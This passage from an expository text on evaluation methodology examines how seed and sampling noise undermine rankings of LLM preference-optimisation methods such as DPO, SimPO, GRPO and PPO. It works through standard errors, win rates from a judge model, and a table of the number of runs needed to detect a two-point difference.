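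The MATH scores range from 26.5% to 27.0%. With 5,000 problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so chance could explain the whole range. The paper describes SimPO as rising from last place on GSM8K to second on MATH, but the MATH scores are too close to support a ranking. The claim that the spread shrank 36-fold is also unreliable, because the smaller spread is mostly due to chance.

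All the training problems came from GSM8K, so the MATH test measured transfer to harder problems. No method's advantage appeared to carry over, but this doesn't show that the methods would perform equally well if trained on problems like those in MATH. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who trained larger models on a different set of worked solutions, found a gap of almost four points on MATH500 between two groups of losses. Testing the effect of difficulty requires training and testing on both easy and hard problems.

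### More runs, but no repeats

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, using 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on TL;DR summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data. For each algorithm and task, they tried 27 combinations of settings: three learning rates, three strengths of KL penalty and three values of a setting specific to the algorithm. This makes the comparison much fairer to methods with unusual default settings. But the paper reports no repeats with different seeds, so its results are of little use for estimating seed noise.

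They then compared the best model from each search with its SFT version on 200 prompts. The table shows some of the win rates, as judged by a 7-billion-parameter model. REINFORCE is a simple reinforcement-learning method, and best-of-N cloning trains a model to imitate the best of several answers.

| Algorithm | TL;DR | Anthropic dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO (online) | 69 | 69 |
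| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |

With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.3 points. GRPO's six-point lead over DPO on TL;DR therefore has a $z$ of only 1.3. Its 17-point lead over PPO has a $z$ of 3.7, just above the 3.6 that the Bonferroni correction requires for the 136 possible pairs of algorithms. These standard errors don't include seed noise, so even the lead over PPO is less certain than its $z$ suggests.

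Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the consistently best algorithms, but on the dialogues it did no better than the SFT model. Sampling error alone can't explain the 18-point drop between tasks. They also collected new preferences during DPO training, so their strong DPO results don't apply to offline DPO.

The judge was right only about 70% of the time. If its errors are random, a true win rate of $w$ appears as $0.3 + 0.4w$, and a true gap of ten points shrinks to four. Detecting the gap then takes about six times as many prompts as with a perfect judge.

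### How many runs a two-point difference takes

Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points between two methods, with a 5% risk of a false positive. The standard error of the difference then has to be at most $2/(1.96+0.84)$, or 0.71 points. For $S$ runs of each method on the same $n$ items, this means

$$\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2}{n} + \frac{2s^2}{S}} \;\le\; \frac{0.02}{1.96+0.84}.$$

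Here $s$ is the standard deviation of scores across runs with different seeds. It includes the noise from sampling answers, because each run is scored on its own sampled answers. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on reinforcement learning for language models, Verma (2026) warns against using the variation between checkpoints of a single run instead, because that measures something else.

The other unknown, $\omega^2$, is the variance across items of the difference between the methods' average scores. On MATH500, Wang found that the paired standard error from items was less than half that from sampled answers, so items contribute at most a fifth of the variance. For models that score near 50%, $\omega^2$ is therefore about 0.05 or less, and the table uses 0.05.

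| Standard deviation between seeds | Runs per method, 1,319 items | Runs per method, 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 points (like DPO at 1.5B) | 9 | 3 |
| 1.5 points | 35 | 11 |
| 2.2 points (like SimPO at 1.5B) | 74 | 24 |
| 4.4 points (like the Greek SFT runs) | 296 | 95 |

The smallest run counts are slightly too low, because a few runs give a poor estimate of $s$. With 500 items, the noise from the items alone is one point, which is too much for any number of runs to be enough. Correcting for 19 comparisons lowers the permitted standard error to 0.52 points. GSM8K's 1,319 problems are then too few as well, and with 5,000 items the number of runs needed in the first row rises from three to seven.

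Reducing $s$ can take less compute than adding runs, because the number of runs needed depends on the square of $s$. Verma found that results from one training set-up varied about a third as much between seeds as results from another, which cut the seeds needed for the same claim from 56 to about seven.

The compute needed depends mostly on model size. In the OXRL study, a DPO run took about 0.33 GPU-hours at 1.5B and six at 7B. Twenty-four runs of each of two methods would take about 16 GPU-hours at 1.5B and 288 at 7B. An evaluator who has enough compute for only three runs at 7B should still do them and publish the interval, but shouldn't use a two-point lead to choose between the methods.
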